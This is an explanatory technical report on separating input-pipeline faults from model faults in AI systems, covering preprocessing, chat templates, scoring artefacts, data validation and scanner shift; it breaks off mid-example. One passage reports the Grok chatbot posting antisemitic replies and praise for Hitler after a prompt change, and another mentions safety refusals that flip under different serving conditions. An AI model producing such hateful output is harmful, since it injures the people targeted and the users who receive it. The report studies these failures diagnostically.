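# Separating input-pipeline validation from model validation when diagnosing AI failures

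## What stands between the world and the model, and why a failed test does not name the culprit

In an AI system, software converts raw input from a camera, a database or a person at a keyboard into numbers the trained model can process. More software then turns the model's output into a label, a reply or an action. Input-pipeline validation checks the conversion into numbers by itself, while model validation checks what the trained model does with correct numbers. The distinction matters most after a failure, because a defect in either the conversion or the model can produce the same wrong answer.

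The *input pipeline* is everything that turns events in the world into the numbers a model receives: acquisition, preprocessing, tokenization (splitting text into numbered units called tokens), templates, retrieved text and tool results. The *model* is the trained weights (the numerical parameters set in training) and the fixed computation they define, from input numbers to output probabilities. The *serving stack* is the software and hardware that run the model, including batching (processing several requests together), kernels (low-level arithmetic routines), sampling settings and output parsers. When a model runs as an agent or in a test, a program called the *harness* builds the prompts, provides the tools and keeps the history.

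Leaving the serving stack aside for a moment, the path of an input is a composition of functions, each working on the result of the one inside it:

output = model(tokenize(preprocess(acquire(world))))

### A photograph and a request

A photograph must be acquired and preprocessed before it reaches an image classifier. Acquisition covers the lens, the sensor and the file the camera writes, and its faults are physical or clerical, such as glare, a smeared lens or a picture filed under the wrong record. Preprocessing then turns the file into a fixed-size grid of numbers, and *SysNoise* (2023) catalogues how that step can vary. Libraries such as OpenCV, Pillow and FFmpeg decode the same JPEG file into slightly different pixel values, partly because some use a faster version of the transform that recovers the pixels. Resizing estimates values at positions where the original has none, for example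 by copying the closest pixel (nearest-neighbour interpolation) or by taking a weighted average of the four around it (bilinear interpolation). Many hardware decoders also store pictures in a compact brightness-and-colour format, and converting back to red, green and blue does not give quite the same values as direct decoding.

An ordinary classifier has no tokenizer, so the array goes straight to the model, which the serving stack may run at 16-bit or 8-bit precision instead of the usual 32-bit. *SysNoise* tested more than 20 models under settings that differed from those used in training. Performance fell by up to 9.97% in image classification and 10.67% in object detection, with no attacker involved. In *MLModelScope* (2020), leaving out the centre crop changed top-1 accuracy, the share of pictures whose highest-ranked label is correct, by 1.45% to 7.5%. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are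 Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) reports that differences in JPEG quality that people can hardly see can reorder closely matched models on a leaderboard. These faults seldom raise an error message, because the array has the right shape and the model still returns a label.

A request to a tool-using language model passes through more steps. Suppose a user asks an assistant to look up a customer by date of birth. The harness gathers the operator's standing instructions (the *system prompt*), descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. A *chat template* then combines these into a single marked-up text, in the format the model learned to read in training. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a departure from the template as small as a missing newline or a trailing space can significantly degrade a model in deployment. The tokenizer then cuts the text into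 tokens. The same text can usually be divided in many ways, and the *canonical tokenization* is the division that the model's own tokenizer produces. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, the serving stack picks one and appends it, and the process repeats. If the finished text contains a tool call, a parser extracts it, and the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation history.

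For an agent, then, the composition above describes a single step. Writing h for the history and t for the step, the whole run is a loop:

input(t) = tokenize(template(h(t)))

output(t) = serve(model, input(t))

h(t+1) = h(t) + output(t) + tool(output(t))

A defect anywhere in the loop can come back as input at the next step. In tests of the open-source models described in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the model sometimes named a field "date_of_birth" where the tool required "dob", causing validation errors and retries. Fixing the mismatch in one evaluation run raised accuracy on BFCL, a benchmark of tool calling, from 74.65% to 76.98%. The harness can also lose information from the tool's output. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a harness that shortens a long output and cuts the one failed test the model needed to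 know about.

### What a failed test refutes

A test adds a scorer to the end of the chain. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write the score of a model m as a composition of its own:

S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

A benchmark score depends not only on the model but also on the dataset, the rule that turns it into prompts, the inference procedure, the way answers are extracted and scored, and the way results are aggregated into one number. In an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten language models, a single choice in this setup could move a score by more than 80 percentage points. One benchmark stopped generation at the first line break. Qwen3.6, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, produced a line break inside the reasoning, so the benchmark recorded an empty answer. Letting the model finish and removing the reasoning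 before extracting the answer recovered 85.9 points.

Scoring faults can also inflate a model's score. The scorer described in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) took the last option mentioned in a response as the answer, so it penalised models that answered first and then explained why the alternatives were wrong. On one probe, this gave a fine-tuned model a spurious 29.8-point advantage. The researchers believed the result and wrote it up before withdrawing it.

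A test relies on the assumption that a sound model, pipeline, serving stack and scoring method will together produce a good result. A bad result therefore shows only that at least one of the four is unsound. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem. A hypothesis yields predictions only when combined with assumptions about instruments and surroundings, so a failed prediction shows that there is an error somewhere in the group but not where. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates how little a general rule helps. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory, proposed an unseen planet and found Neptune. When they tried the same approach with Mercury, they proposed a planet called Vulcan that does not exist.

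Developers can record the value after every pipeline stage and replace one part at a time. To check those values, they can use a *golden input*, a stored input for which the correct value after each stage is known. Without some such record, the output may give no information about which part failed. *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a class of constructed pictures. Common resizing routines use whole-number weights, so certain changes to the original picture cancel out exactly. The researchers used such changes to add a visible mark that reverses the correct answer, producing pairs of pictures that reach the model as bit-identical numbers. Because no model can tell the two apart, its average accuracy on a pair is exactly one half, however long it reasons. Of the 20 resize configurations they screened, 17 allowed this construction.

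The pairs are artificial, and Cakiroglu and colleagues say that the pairs alone do not diagnose a natural error. But the same ambiguity arises in ordinary cases, where a model that never received the decisive detail can give the same wrong answer as one that received it and did not use it.

A passed test also depends on both the pipeline and the model, and two faults can cancel out. For example, a broken template can cause malformed answers that a lenient scorer then accepts.

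### Faults, failures and what each kind of validation misses

Engineers distinguish a *fault*, a defect in a part, from a *failure*, wrong behaviour of the whole. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a standard reference, places an *error* between them, meaning a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault stays dormant until it causes an error, and many errors never reach the output. In the photograph example, the wrong interpolation routine is the fault, the shifted pixel values are the error and the wrong label is the failure. The label may well be right for most photographs anyway, so such a fault can go unnoticed in a product for months.

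Usage of "error" and "fault" varies. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) follows an international standard in which the error, often a human mistake, comes before the fault.

The specification can also be at fault. Avizienis and colleagues count it as a failure when a system follows a specification that did not adequately describe its purpose. Tests can be poorly specified too. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* cites tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that asked for a script without saying where to save it, although the tests checked only one location, so an agent could fail even if every component worked.

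*Fault attribution* means deciding which component, or combination of components, caused a failure. Combinations make this difficult. Gupta and colleagues measured gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, at 42% on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of software repair tasks, while OpenAI had published 62%. At a high sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more frequent, the model occasionally misplaced a formatting marker. The server turned the garbled text into what looked like an ordinary tool call with a nonsensical name or no arguments, and the harness rejected it. The model received only the rejection, and in one run it abandoned a file it had been right to open. Correcting the server and adding a retry rule raised the score to 64.64%.

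Gupta and colleagues blame the server for the failure because the parse errors stopped when they repaired it without changing the model's weights. That is a good reason, but the model did produce the malformed text, and the temperature setting made this more likely, so blaming the server partly reflects where the repair was easiest.

Validating a system's parts can't replace validating the whole system, or vice versa. According to *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026), end-to-end tests of systems built from several neural networks detect failures without assigning them to a component, while isolated tests of components miss faults that arise from their interaction. Developers of coding agents face the first problem when they watch a composite score move by a few points and "have no idea why it changed" (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026, *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*). Khlaaf objects to borrowing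 methods from hardware safety, which concentrate on defects in parts and leave out system-level failures.

Researchers have long tracked failures both in individual components and in the system as a whole. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) measured both, but its method handled only workflows without loops, so it would not cover the agent described above. One proposed way to connect the two levels is the *contract*, a written statement of what a component may assume about its input and what it guarantees about its output.

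### Hard cases for the boundary

The system prompt belongs to the input pipeline, because it is text that reaches the model as input numbers and an operator can change it in minutes without touching the weights. One could also argue that it belongs with the model, since the developer often writes it and it shapes the product's character much as training does. The distinction mattered in July 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that an update, live for 16 hours, had brought back old instructions, including one to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering. In a statement quoted by Wccftech, xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". That accurately describes what had changed but does not fully explain the behaviour, because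 the same instructions would have done much less harm if the model had declined to praise Hitler whatever the tone of the thread.

Retrieved documents are also part of the input pipeline, as were the other users' posts in Grok's context. Every stage may deliver this text exactly as somebody wrote it, and the text may still be false or vile. The question is then whether the system should have fetched it. If the model wrote the search query, a bad document may also result from a bad query. Someone judging a search assistant as a product could reasonably treat the model, retriever and index as one unit.

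A model's earlier reasoning starts as its output and returns as its input. When it returns, it counts as part of the input pipeline, because the harness and the template determine whether the model receives it and in what form. The right form depends on the model. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, explains in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that its interface checks that users pass earlier thinking back correctly. The serving path for gpt-oss that Gupta and colleagues describe deliberately drops earlier reasoning and rebuilds the rest of the turn from structured fields, so the new tokens may differ from those the model generated. Someone who regards an agent's whole run as one long computation could treat the reasoning as working memory inside the model, and would call its loss damage to the model.

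The tokenizer is perhaps the hardest component to classify. It ships with the weights, and its numbering makes sense only to the model that trained with it, which is a good reason to certify the two together. This report counts it as part of the pipeline because it is a separate, replaceable program and engineers can check its output exactly without running the model. Chat templates also depend on particular weights, so a template that is correct for one model can be a fault for another in the same family. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) used four sizes of one model family and found that the templates shipped with the two larger models add an empty reasoning block, while those shipped with the two smaller ones do not. The researchers kept each model's own template because a swap would have started the smaller models' answers from a pattern absent from their instruction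 tuning.

Sampling settings belong to the serving stack, since the model as defined above ends at probabilities. But developers tune and publish results at particular settings, so the settings are arguably part of what they validated. When users reported anomalous benchmark scores for K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI attributed a significant portion of them to misused settings and began enforcing a temperature of 1.0 and a related cutoff, top-p, of 0.95. Numerical precision is a similar case, since an evaluator might fairly call a model with weights rounded to 8 bits a different model.

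### Run-time input and training data

All of this concerns the input a system receives at run time, but training has its own data pipeline, whose faults end up in the weights. A classifier trained on mislabelled pictures can give wrong answers even when the run-time pipeline is flawless, and checking live inputs will not reveal the fault. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) lists poor training data and poor inference data together as sources of faults. Fixing the first requires retraining or some other change to the weights, while fixing the second requires correcting the data feed or the code.

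The two pipelines are connected because a run-time stage can be "correct" in either of two senses: faithful to the world, or the same as in training. The ordinary resize that the model expects erases the decisive mark in Cakiroglu and colleagues' pictures. A better decoder than the one used in training might produce more accurate pixels but a worse label. Developers can also train a model on varied formats. *K2-Horizon* exposed its model to nine combinations of formats for describing and calling tools, then chose Markdown descriptions at run time because they were about 18.5% more token-efficient than JSON. An operator could quickly reverse that run-time choice, but the training choice is built into the weights.

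Inputs can shift without any fault. A *population change* is a real change in the people or things the data describe, rather than in how someone records them. If the weights in a hospital's records rise gradually over ten years, the patients have probably grown heavier, whereas a doubling overnight probably means that somebody switched from kilograms to pounds.

### Why separate certificates are worth asking about

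Moonshot AI publishes its weights, and other companies run them. When it compared its own service with outside providers, it found widespread differences, and it warned in its Kimi post that trust in open models will collapse if users cannot tell "model capability defects" from "engineering implementation deviations". Developers and providers each have an interest in blaming the other for poor results, and customers can seldom tell from outside who is right. To find out, they need to compare the *deployed stack*, the pipeline and serving stack that users get, with a *reference stack* known to run the model as its developer intended.

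The same comparison matters for safety. A model may refuse a dangerous request on the reference stack but comply with it on the deployed one. This is a *flip*, a change in the label a grader gives a model's answer when the prompt is the same and only the conditions differ. In that case, a certificate for the weights alone could be accurate but of little use to the public. A certificate for the whole product avoids that problem but covers only one configuration, and an edit to the template or a new server version puts it in doubt. Evaluators therefore have to decide whether to certify the input pipeline separately from the model, and whether sound certificates for each part would support any claim about the system people use.

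## Checking data acquisition and preprocessing

Engineers can check the first stages of the input pipeline without running the model, because a decoded picture or a customer's age is right or wrong regardless of the model's output. Companies that retrained their models on fresh data every few hours or days built the first widely used tools for this between about 2015 and 2019. Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues argued in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019) that errors in the input data can cancel any gain in the speed or accuracy of learning. Their employer, Google, was by then validating petabytes of production data every day, according to Colyer's *Putting Machine Learning into Production Systems*. Amazon's library Deequ, described in *deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines*, profiled large datasets and suggested rules for checking them.

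Data faults remain common. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners at six organisations, including banks and online shops. Data integrity problems were the main kind of failure in six of the seven groups.

### Schema, units and ranges

A schema lists the columns a dataset should have and specifies each column's type, which values it may take, and whether it may be empty. Google's open-source library TensorFlow Data Validation drafts a schema from earlier datasets, and an engineer approves it. The library then compares each new batch with the schema. *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (2021) explains that when a batch breaks a rule, the user decides whether to correct the data or change the schema.

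Schema validation catches a renamed column, a date stored as free text or a negative age, but it can miss a change of units. If a hospital's records switch from kilograms to pounds, a 70-kilogram adult's weight is recorded as 154. That is still a possible weight in kilograms, so a rule that checks single values accepts it. A rule about the batch average would catch the switch, as would a separate field for the unit.

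Only two of the seven focus groups had written down rules about what their data or predictions should look like. One team expected about 5% of its predictions to be positive and treated a jump to 20% as a clear sign of trouble with either the population or the model. A broken data feed could cause the same jump, so the rule is useful for detecting a problem but not for identifying its cause. In five groups, much of this knowledge was unwritten and held by colleagues, who complained when an output looked odd.

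A schema also misses values that are well formed but wrong. Gao, Hart and Sullivan (2026), in *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, compared a model's measurements of ultrasound pictures with the hospital's records. They also traced the skull by hand in all 28 pictures. Eighteen tracings were within 8% of the record and the other ten were off by at least 17%, so they concluded that those ten records did not correspond to their pictures. A head circumference from the wrong file is still plausible, and only a second measurement of the same picture exposed the mix-up.

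False alarms at this stage can stop a working product from updating. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz et al., 2023) describes how an alarm at Meta can block the release of a retrained model. Engineers who block too often leave users with an out-of-date model, but they risk releasing a broken one if they block too seldom. False alarms are a particular problem in text columns, where *Auto-Validate* (Song, 2021) found that existing tools raised many of them and often needed a person to step in. An engineer who is tired of alarms can also widen the schema until the faulty data fit.

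### Golden inputs after every stage

A schema describes what data should look like in general, whereas a golden input has one known correct value at each stage. To make one for images, an engineer runs a stored file through the reference stack and saves the array of numbers after decoding, resizing and normalisation (rescaling the pixel values to the range the model expects), one array per stage. The engineer then runs the same file through the deployed pipeline and starts looking for the fault at the first stage where the two sets of arrays differ.

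*Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) used this principle to build a large public dataset. It processed images from ImageNet, a standard classification benchmark, with three decoders and six resizing methods, first varying the decoder with the resizing method fixed, then doing the reverse. The dataset stored the processed arrays instead of JPEG files, so users couldn't introduce new differences by decoding the images again.

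Comparing the models' input arrays is safer than comparing preprocessing settings. Shocher (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, shows that halving an image's size twice generally gives a different result from reducing it to a quarter in one step. Two teams could therefore specify the same scaling method and final size but feed their models different arrays if one stores a half-size copy first.

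The ultrasound study shows that the choice of stored files matters a lot. The model takes images that are one and a half times as wide as they are high. Gao and colleagues trained it on HC18, a hospital benchmark whose images already had that shape after cropping, so stretching an image to fit gave the same result as padding it to keep its proportions. But the handheld probe they wanted to use produces frames that are taller than they are wide, and stretching these to fit compresses the head more than twofold along one axis.

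The researchers tested both preprocessing methods with the same five sets of trained weights on the same handheld pictures. For heads averaging 312 mm in circumference, the average error was 49.45 mm with stretching and 16.12 mm with a pipeline that kept the proportions and cropped around the head. The researchers mapped each result back through the exact inverse of its own preprocessing, so the comparison isolates that step. The study covers only 18 patients at one clinic, but a threefold difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Testing with a golden input from the benchmark would not have revealed this difference, because both methods produce identical arrays there.

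Changing the model's weights helped much less than fixing the pipeline. Once the pipeline kept the pictures' proportions, fine-tuning on up to 27 handheld pictures never improved the model significantly, and fine-tuning on two made it worse. Part of the remaining error came from the reference measurements, which the hospital had taken with equipment other than the handheld device. The error fell to 10.48 mm when measured against hand tracings of the same handheld pictures.

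Golden inputs test the software but not the sensor. The stored file enters the pipeline after the lens, so the comparison will still pass even if the lens is cracked. Checking acquisition requires putting a known object in front of the device or measuring the same object on two devices.

False alarms come mainly from a tolerance that is too strict. If the arrays must match to the last bit, harmless library updates will fail the test, but a loose tolerance will miss the small decoder differences that lowered accuracy in *SysNoise*. A false alarm here usually takes up some hours of an engineer's time before a release, which is better than interrupting a live product.

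Some teams avoid the problem by writing the preprocessing once. In *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of DINOv2 for Large-Scale Font Classification* (2026), a single function pads, resizes and normalises every picture, and every way of running the model calls it. A mistake in a shared function then affects training and use alike, which is often less harmful than a mismatch. *A Shared-Backbone Approach for Multi-Task MedMNIST Classification* (2026) gives a striking case. Its researchers trained a classifier on medical pictures 64 pixels wide and tested it on 28-pixel pictures enlarged to 64. When they retrained it on pictures that had gone through the same enlargement, and so contained less detail, its overall F1 score rose from 0.57 to 0.73. (F1 combines precision, the share of positive predictions that are right, with recall, the share of real positives the model finds.)

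### Missing and stale values

Data feeds also break after release, and the first sign is usually missing values. A join (the operation that matches rows of one table to rows of another) fails to match a row, or a logging tool on a phone stops sending a field. Most pipelines then fill the gap with zero or an average because the model requires a number. Missing values therefore have to be counted before the filling step, because afterward every field has a value.

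A stale value is harder to notice because it was once correct. In the 2025 focus groups, a practitioner described a table that failed to refresh, which left a second table built from it incomplete. Comparing each table's last update with its schedule can reveal this. Row counts catch a related fault, missing rows. A participant in the same group recalled that their team took months to notice that one of its own filters was discarding a quarter of its data. Every remaining row was valid, so neither a schema check nor a count of empty fields would have found the problem.

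False alarms can lead engineers to ignore this kind of check. Engineers at Meta originally received an alert whenever the share of filled-in values in a feature, one of the model's input columns, dropped by more than 30%. Shankar and colleagues report that the alerts were so often false that engineers silenced them. Some found that hand-tuned thresholds worked better, but the tuning took too much effort and they eventually abandoned the method.

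Many of these "false" alarms were presumably correct about the data. A model with tens of thousands of features can lose an unimportant one and predict as well as before. Shankar and colleagues therefore call a day's data corrupted only if a model retrained on it performs worse. This definition suits an on-call engineer, who needs to know whether a problem requires immediate attention. But it no longer separates checking the data from checking the model, because the same broken column would count as corrupted for one model and sound for another. If a certificate covers only the pipeline and has to remain valid after the current model is replaced, it seems better to record that the column is broken, whether or not the model performs worse.

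Testing the model is also no substitute for checking the data. Before release, Meta tests each retrained model on recent data held back from training. If a bug has corrupted the recent data, it has probably corrupted the held-back portion too, and the new model passes. Shankar and colleagues give the example of an app release with broken sound. The audio features go wrong, and models retrained in that period learn from the wrong values. When somebody repairs the sound, performance drops again because the models' weights still reflect those values.

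One team in the focus groups greatly reduced false alarms by acting only when several signals changed together, such as the share of empty values in a feature and the distribution of the model's predictions. However, this approach misses faults that have not yet changed any prediction.

### Comparing training data with live data

The broadest check compares the distribution of each feature in live data with its distribution in training data or in a recent period. Engineers can compare averages or whole histograms. A common measure is the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one histogram into the other, where work depends on how much has to move and how far. The switch from kilograms to pounds shows up immediately in this distance.

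Ordinary life shows up too. Clicks rise at weekends and purchases rise before holidays. Shankar and colleagues describe a rolling range for a daily statistic Q, such as the average of a feature, which follows these movements better than fixed limits:

average of Q over the last 7 days ± z × (standard deviation of Q over the last 7 days)

Here z is the number of standard deviations a value may differ from the average before it triggers an alarm. With a rolling range, a fault that lasts a week becomes part of the average and stops triggering the alarm, and a sensor that loses accuracy slowly may never trigger it. Keeping a fixed copy of the training data as a second baseline avoids this, but it brings back the seasonal alarms.

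Checking more features produces more false alarms. If a daily test wrongly flags 1% of healthy features, a model with 20,000 features produces about 200 false alarms a day. Meta's GATE method groups features that usually move together and raises an alarm only when a whole group behaves abnormally. On two Instagram datasets, its precision (the share of alarms that matched a real drop in performance) was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier method. In one incident, engineers had spent several days looking for the cause of a performance drop in a model with more than 10,000 features, most of which had at least one abnormal statistic. The feature names in GATE's most abnormal group pointed to an audio bug. Microsoft has also moved away from handwritten rules. *Auto-Validate by-History* (2023) derives rules from a pipeline's past runs. In tests on 2,000 production pipelines, it substantially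 outperformed commercial tools, even with as little as seven days of history.

These comparisons can miss serious faults. If a join attaches each customer's purchases to the wrong customer, every column keeps the same histogram, but the rows are wrong. The size of a shift is also a poor guide to its harm. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) tested models that find dividing cells in images of tumour tissue. The average F1 was 0.683 when the training and test images came from the same scanner, and 0.325 when the training images came from one other scanner. The proxy A-distance, a standard measure of how easily a classifier can tell two sets of images apart, did not reflect this loss.

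### The same tissue on five scanners

Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) kept the model weights fixed in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, whereas Aubreville's comparison involved differently trained models. They took 384 glass slides of breast tumours, one per patient, and scanned each on five devices from three manufacturers, so only the device differed between scans of the same slide. They then ran all 1,920 scans through fourteen image encoders, networks that convert a picture into a list of numbers describing it. For each encoder, they used small classifiers, trained on slides from a different collection, to predict tumour grade and three biomarkers from those numbers.

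Most models performed well across scanners when measured by AUC, but their predicted probabilities changed with the scanner. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so it depends only on the order of the predictions. Suppose a slide scores 0.55 on one device and 0.45 on another, and the scores of all the other slides fall with it, leaving their order unchanged. The AUC stays the same, but a hospital that treats anything above 0.5 as high risk would classify this patient as high risk only on the first device. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) cites another study, which found that a fixed threshold catches a different share of true cases once the slides are rescanned.

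None of the 14 encoders was reliably robust, and larger or newer models did not do consistently better. One encoder, Virchow, even separated scans from two devices of the same make and model. Thiringer and colleagues used slides from a single hospital, but *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a test of 20 such models on material from 34 medical centres that also found persistent sensitivity to non-biological differences. The size of the effect depends on the type of imaging. In *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024), a different scanner lowered performance in 11 of 14 settings, most for MRI and least for CT.

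Scanning the same slide twice is the physical counterpart of a golden input. The tissue cannot have changed, so any difference comes from the device. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (Hou and Huang, 2026) used such pairs to learn how a scanner shifts an encoder's output, then corrected new scans using other regions of the same slide as a control. The correction reduced the average distance between the two scanners' outputs by 16.3% to 38.5%, leaving well over half of the distance uncorrected.

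Most organisations have no such pairs. If a hospital buys a scanner and opens a new clinic in the same month, its images change for two reasons at once, and it may wait months for the diagnoses that would show whether the model still works. Statistical corrections exist for a change in how common a disease is, but *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* points out that they assume diseased tissue still looks the way it did. A new scanner breaks that assumption.

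### Falling activity or a failed join

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) offers the most developed treatment of this problem for tabular data. It separates the *data-generating process*, G, from the *materialization process*, M. G is the real-world process that produces people's true features X and outcomes Y, represented by the joint distribution P(X, Y). M is the pipeline that turns X into recorded features X\*, represented by the conditional distribution P(X\* | X). A population change alters G and a pipeline fault alters M, but either can shift the distribution of X\*, the only input the model receives.

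The paper's example is a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will fail to renew, using features that include counts of each person's recent listening. If the recorded activity drops, people may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or an identifier mismatch may have broken the join between users and their listening events, so that the pipeline writes zero for people who listen as much as ever and are no more likely to leave than before. In the paper's test case, the outcomes that would show which explanation is right take 37 days to arrive.

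In a hypothetical group of 100 subscribers, 80 listen and 20 do not. If 10% of the listeners and 60% of the non-listeners leave, there are 20 departures. One day the dashboard shows 60 people with no activity. If 40 listeners really have stopped and now leave at the same rate as the other non-listeners, 40 people will leave in total. If instead the join has failed for half of all users, the dashboard will also show 60 zeros (the 20 real ones and 40 of the 80 listeners), but 20 people will still leave.

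Two standard methods estimate a model's current performance without new labels, and each one builds in an answer to the question. Both start from a reference batch R, older data with known outcomes, and a live batch E, whose outcomes nobody knows yet. *Importance weighting* gives each reference record a weight that makes R resemble E:

weight = (frequency of the record's features in E) / (frequency of those features in R)

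In the invented example, labelled non-listeners get a weight of 3 and labelled listeners get a weight of 0.5. This weighting is correct if people with the same recorded features still leave at the same rate, which is true when listening has really fallen. It isn't true after a failed join, because two thirds of the people with a recorded zero are actually listeners. About 27% of all the people with a recorded zero will then leave, not 60%.

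*Optimal transport* makes the opposite assumption, that the features have changed but the outcomes have not. It pairs live records with reference records to minimize the total distance between them, then gives each live record its partner's known outcome. This suits a failed join, where the same 20 people still leave. If listening has really fallen, the method still assigns 20 departures when there will be 40.

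Leest and colleagues tested both methods on a renewal model using data from a real service. They simulated a change in behaviour by drawing more users with low activity, and a failed join by setting the activity features to zero in a random half of the records. The table gives the average gap between the estimated and the actual F1 score over 30 draws. The "no change" column gives the gap when the old score is used as the estimate.

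| What changed | No change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well on the change it assumes, but on the other change it did worse than assuming no change. When both changes happened together, an engineer would have done better trusting the old score than using either method.

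### Reproducing an observed fault on labelled data

Leest and colleagues propose looking inside the pipeline. The recorded features alone cannot reveal which mechanism changed, but pipeline software often keeps other records that can, such as whether a join found a match or when a table last refreshed. If the share of failed joins has risen from 2% to 50%, the pipeline has changed, whether or not listeners' behavior has. An engineer can then damage the reference data in the same way and run the model on the result. Because the outcomes in R are known, the engineer can score the model on the damaged data. Leest and colleagues work this out for six kinds of fault.

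| Fault | Record to watch | How to reproduce it on reference data |
|---|---|---|
| Missing field | Missing-value flag, before gaps are filled | Blank the field at the live rate, then fill it as the live pipeline does |
| Failed join | Flag for a join without a match | Blank the whole group of joined features at the live rate, then fill it |
| Stale table | Age of the table in use | Substitute values from an older stored copy |
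| Delayed events | Gap between the prediction and the last processed event | Remove the most recent events and recompute the features |
| Changed mapping | Source value together with the resulting feature | Redraw the feature from the relation seen in live data |
| New software version | Version that produced each record | Assign versions at live rates and redraw the features accordingly |

This handles M. For G, the researchers still use importance weighting, but they calculate the weights only from variables that the faults have not affected. If the activity table is broken, they might weight on age and country. The weights then reproduce a change in the mix of users, but not a change in listening among users of the same age and country, because the variable that would show it is broken. The reference data must also contain enough users of every kind found in the live data.

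With both steps in place, V(G_E, M_E) stands for the model's performance under current conditions. V is a measure of performance such as F1, G_E is the population in the live batch, and M_E is the state of the pipeline in that batch, faults included. The gain from repairing one fault is then a difference between two tests:

repair gain of j = V(G_E, M_E[j restored]) − V(G_E, M_E)

Here j is one pipeline operation, such as the profile join. M_E[j restored] is the current pipeline with j returned to its reference-period state and everything else unchanged, including any other faults. Both terms use the population G_E because a repair may help today's users more or less than it would have helped last year's. If F1 is 0.60 now and would be 0.66 with the join repaired, the repair gain is 0.06. Both F1 values are estimates from the weighted reference data, so an engineer can calculate the gain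 before repairing anything.

### How well the estimates hold up

The researchers tested this on twelve public benchmark datasets and three further cases: subscription renewals, taxi journey times and loan defaults. They inserted faults into data whose populations already differed between R and E. With missing values in the renewal data, the estimated F1 score was off by 11.21 points out of 100 when they assumed no change, 9.87 with importance weighting, 15.71 with optimal transport, and 6.84 when they reproduced both the fault and the population change. On the twelve benchmark datasets, the corresponding figures were 4.81, 3.99, 12.22 and 2.63. The combined method was generally the most accurate, with some exceptions. For the loan model's F1 score with missing values, for example, assuming no change gave a smaller error (2.90 against 3.39). The combined method's error of nearly seven points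 on the renewal data is also large when deciding whether to switch a model off.

The estimates of repair gain were closer. In the renewal data with missing values, assuming that a repair would achieve nothing gave an error of 3.25 F1 points. Reproducing the fault alone reduced the error to 2.36 points, and reproducing the population change as well reduced it to 1.55. Adding the population change reduced the average error for every combination of dataset, fault type and performance measure in the study.

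A simulated twelve-week deployment of the renewal model, with five faults at once, shows how this could guide repairs. In week 6, the profile join was failing for a substantial share of users, but repairing it would have gained little, and a changed table of payment types mattered most. In week 9, correcting the currency units in the billing features would have produced by far the largest gain. The combined method identified this repair, although it underestimated the benefit. A test that did not account for the population change estimated that the same repair would be slightly harmful. In week 12, refreshing the stale activity table would have lowered F1, because the loss in recall outweighed the gain in precision. The pipeline's maintainers would presumably refresh it anyway, then adjust the model or its threshold. The method failed once, in week 8, when it missed a sharp deterioration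 that none of the inserted faults had caused and that coincided with a near doubling of the share of subscribers who left.

All the faults in the study were simulated, and most affected records at random. A real join is more likely to fail for a particular group, such as everybody who signed up through a new app, and those people may be more or less likely to leave than the rest. In the main experiments, Leest and colleagues also assumed that somebody had already identified the change and had the records needed to reproduce it, which in practice may be most of the work. To relax this assumption, they combined four faults and revealed only some of them to the method. The average error fell steadily as they revealed more, and with a single fault revealed, the combined method beat importance weighting on every dataset and measure. They did not test the method when an engineer identifies the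 wrong fault, or on pipelines with long chains of dependent tables, where one failure can raise flags in many places.

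## Checking tokenization and chat templates

The chat template and the tokenizer, the last two stages of a language model's input pipeline, are easier to check than a scanner or a customer table. Both are deterministic programs, so each version has only one correct output for a given list of messages.

### From messages to token numbers

Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) gives a short example using a small model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. (Hugging Face hosts open-weight models and maintains Transformers, a widely used library for running them.) A user asks "What's 2+2?" and the assistant answers "4." The harness stores this exchange as a list of two messages, each with a role and a text.

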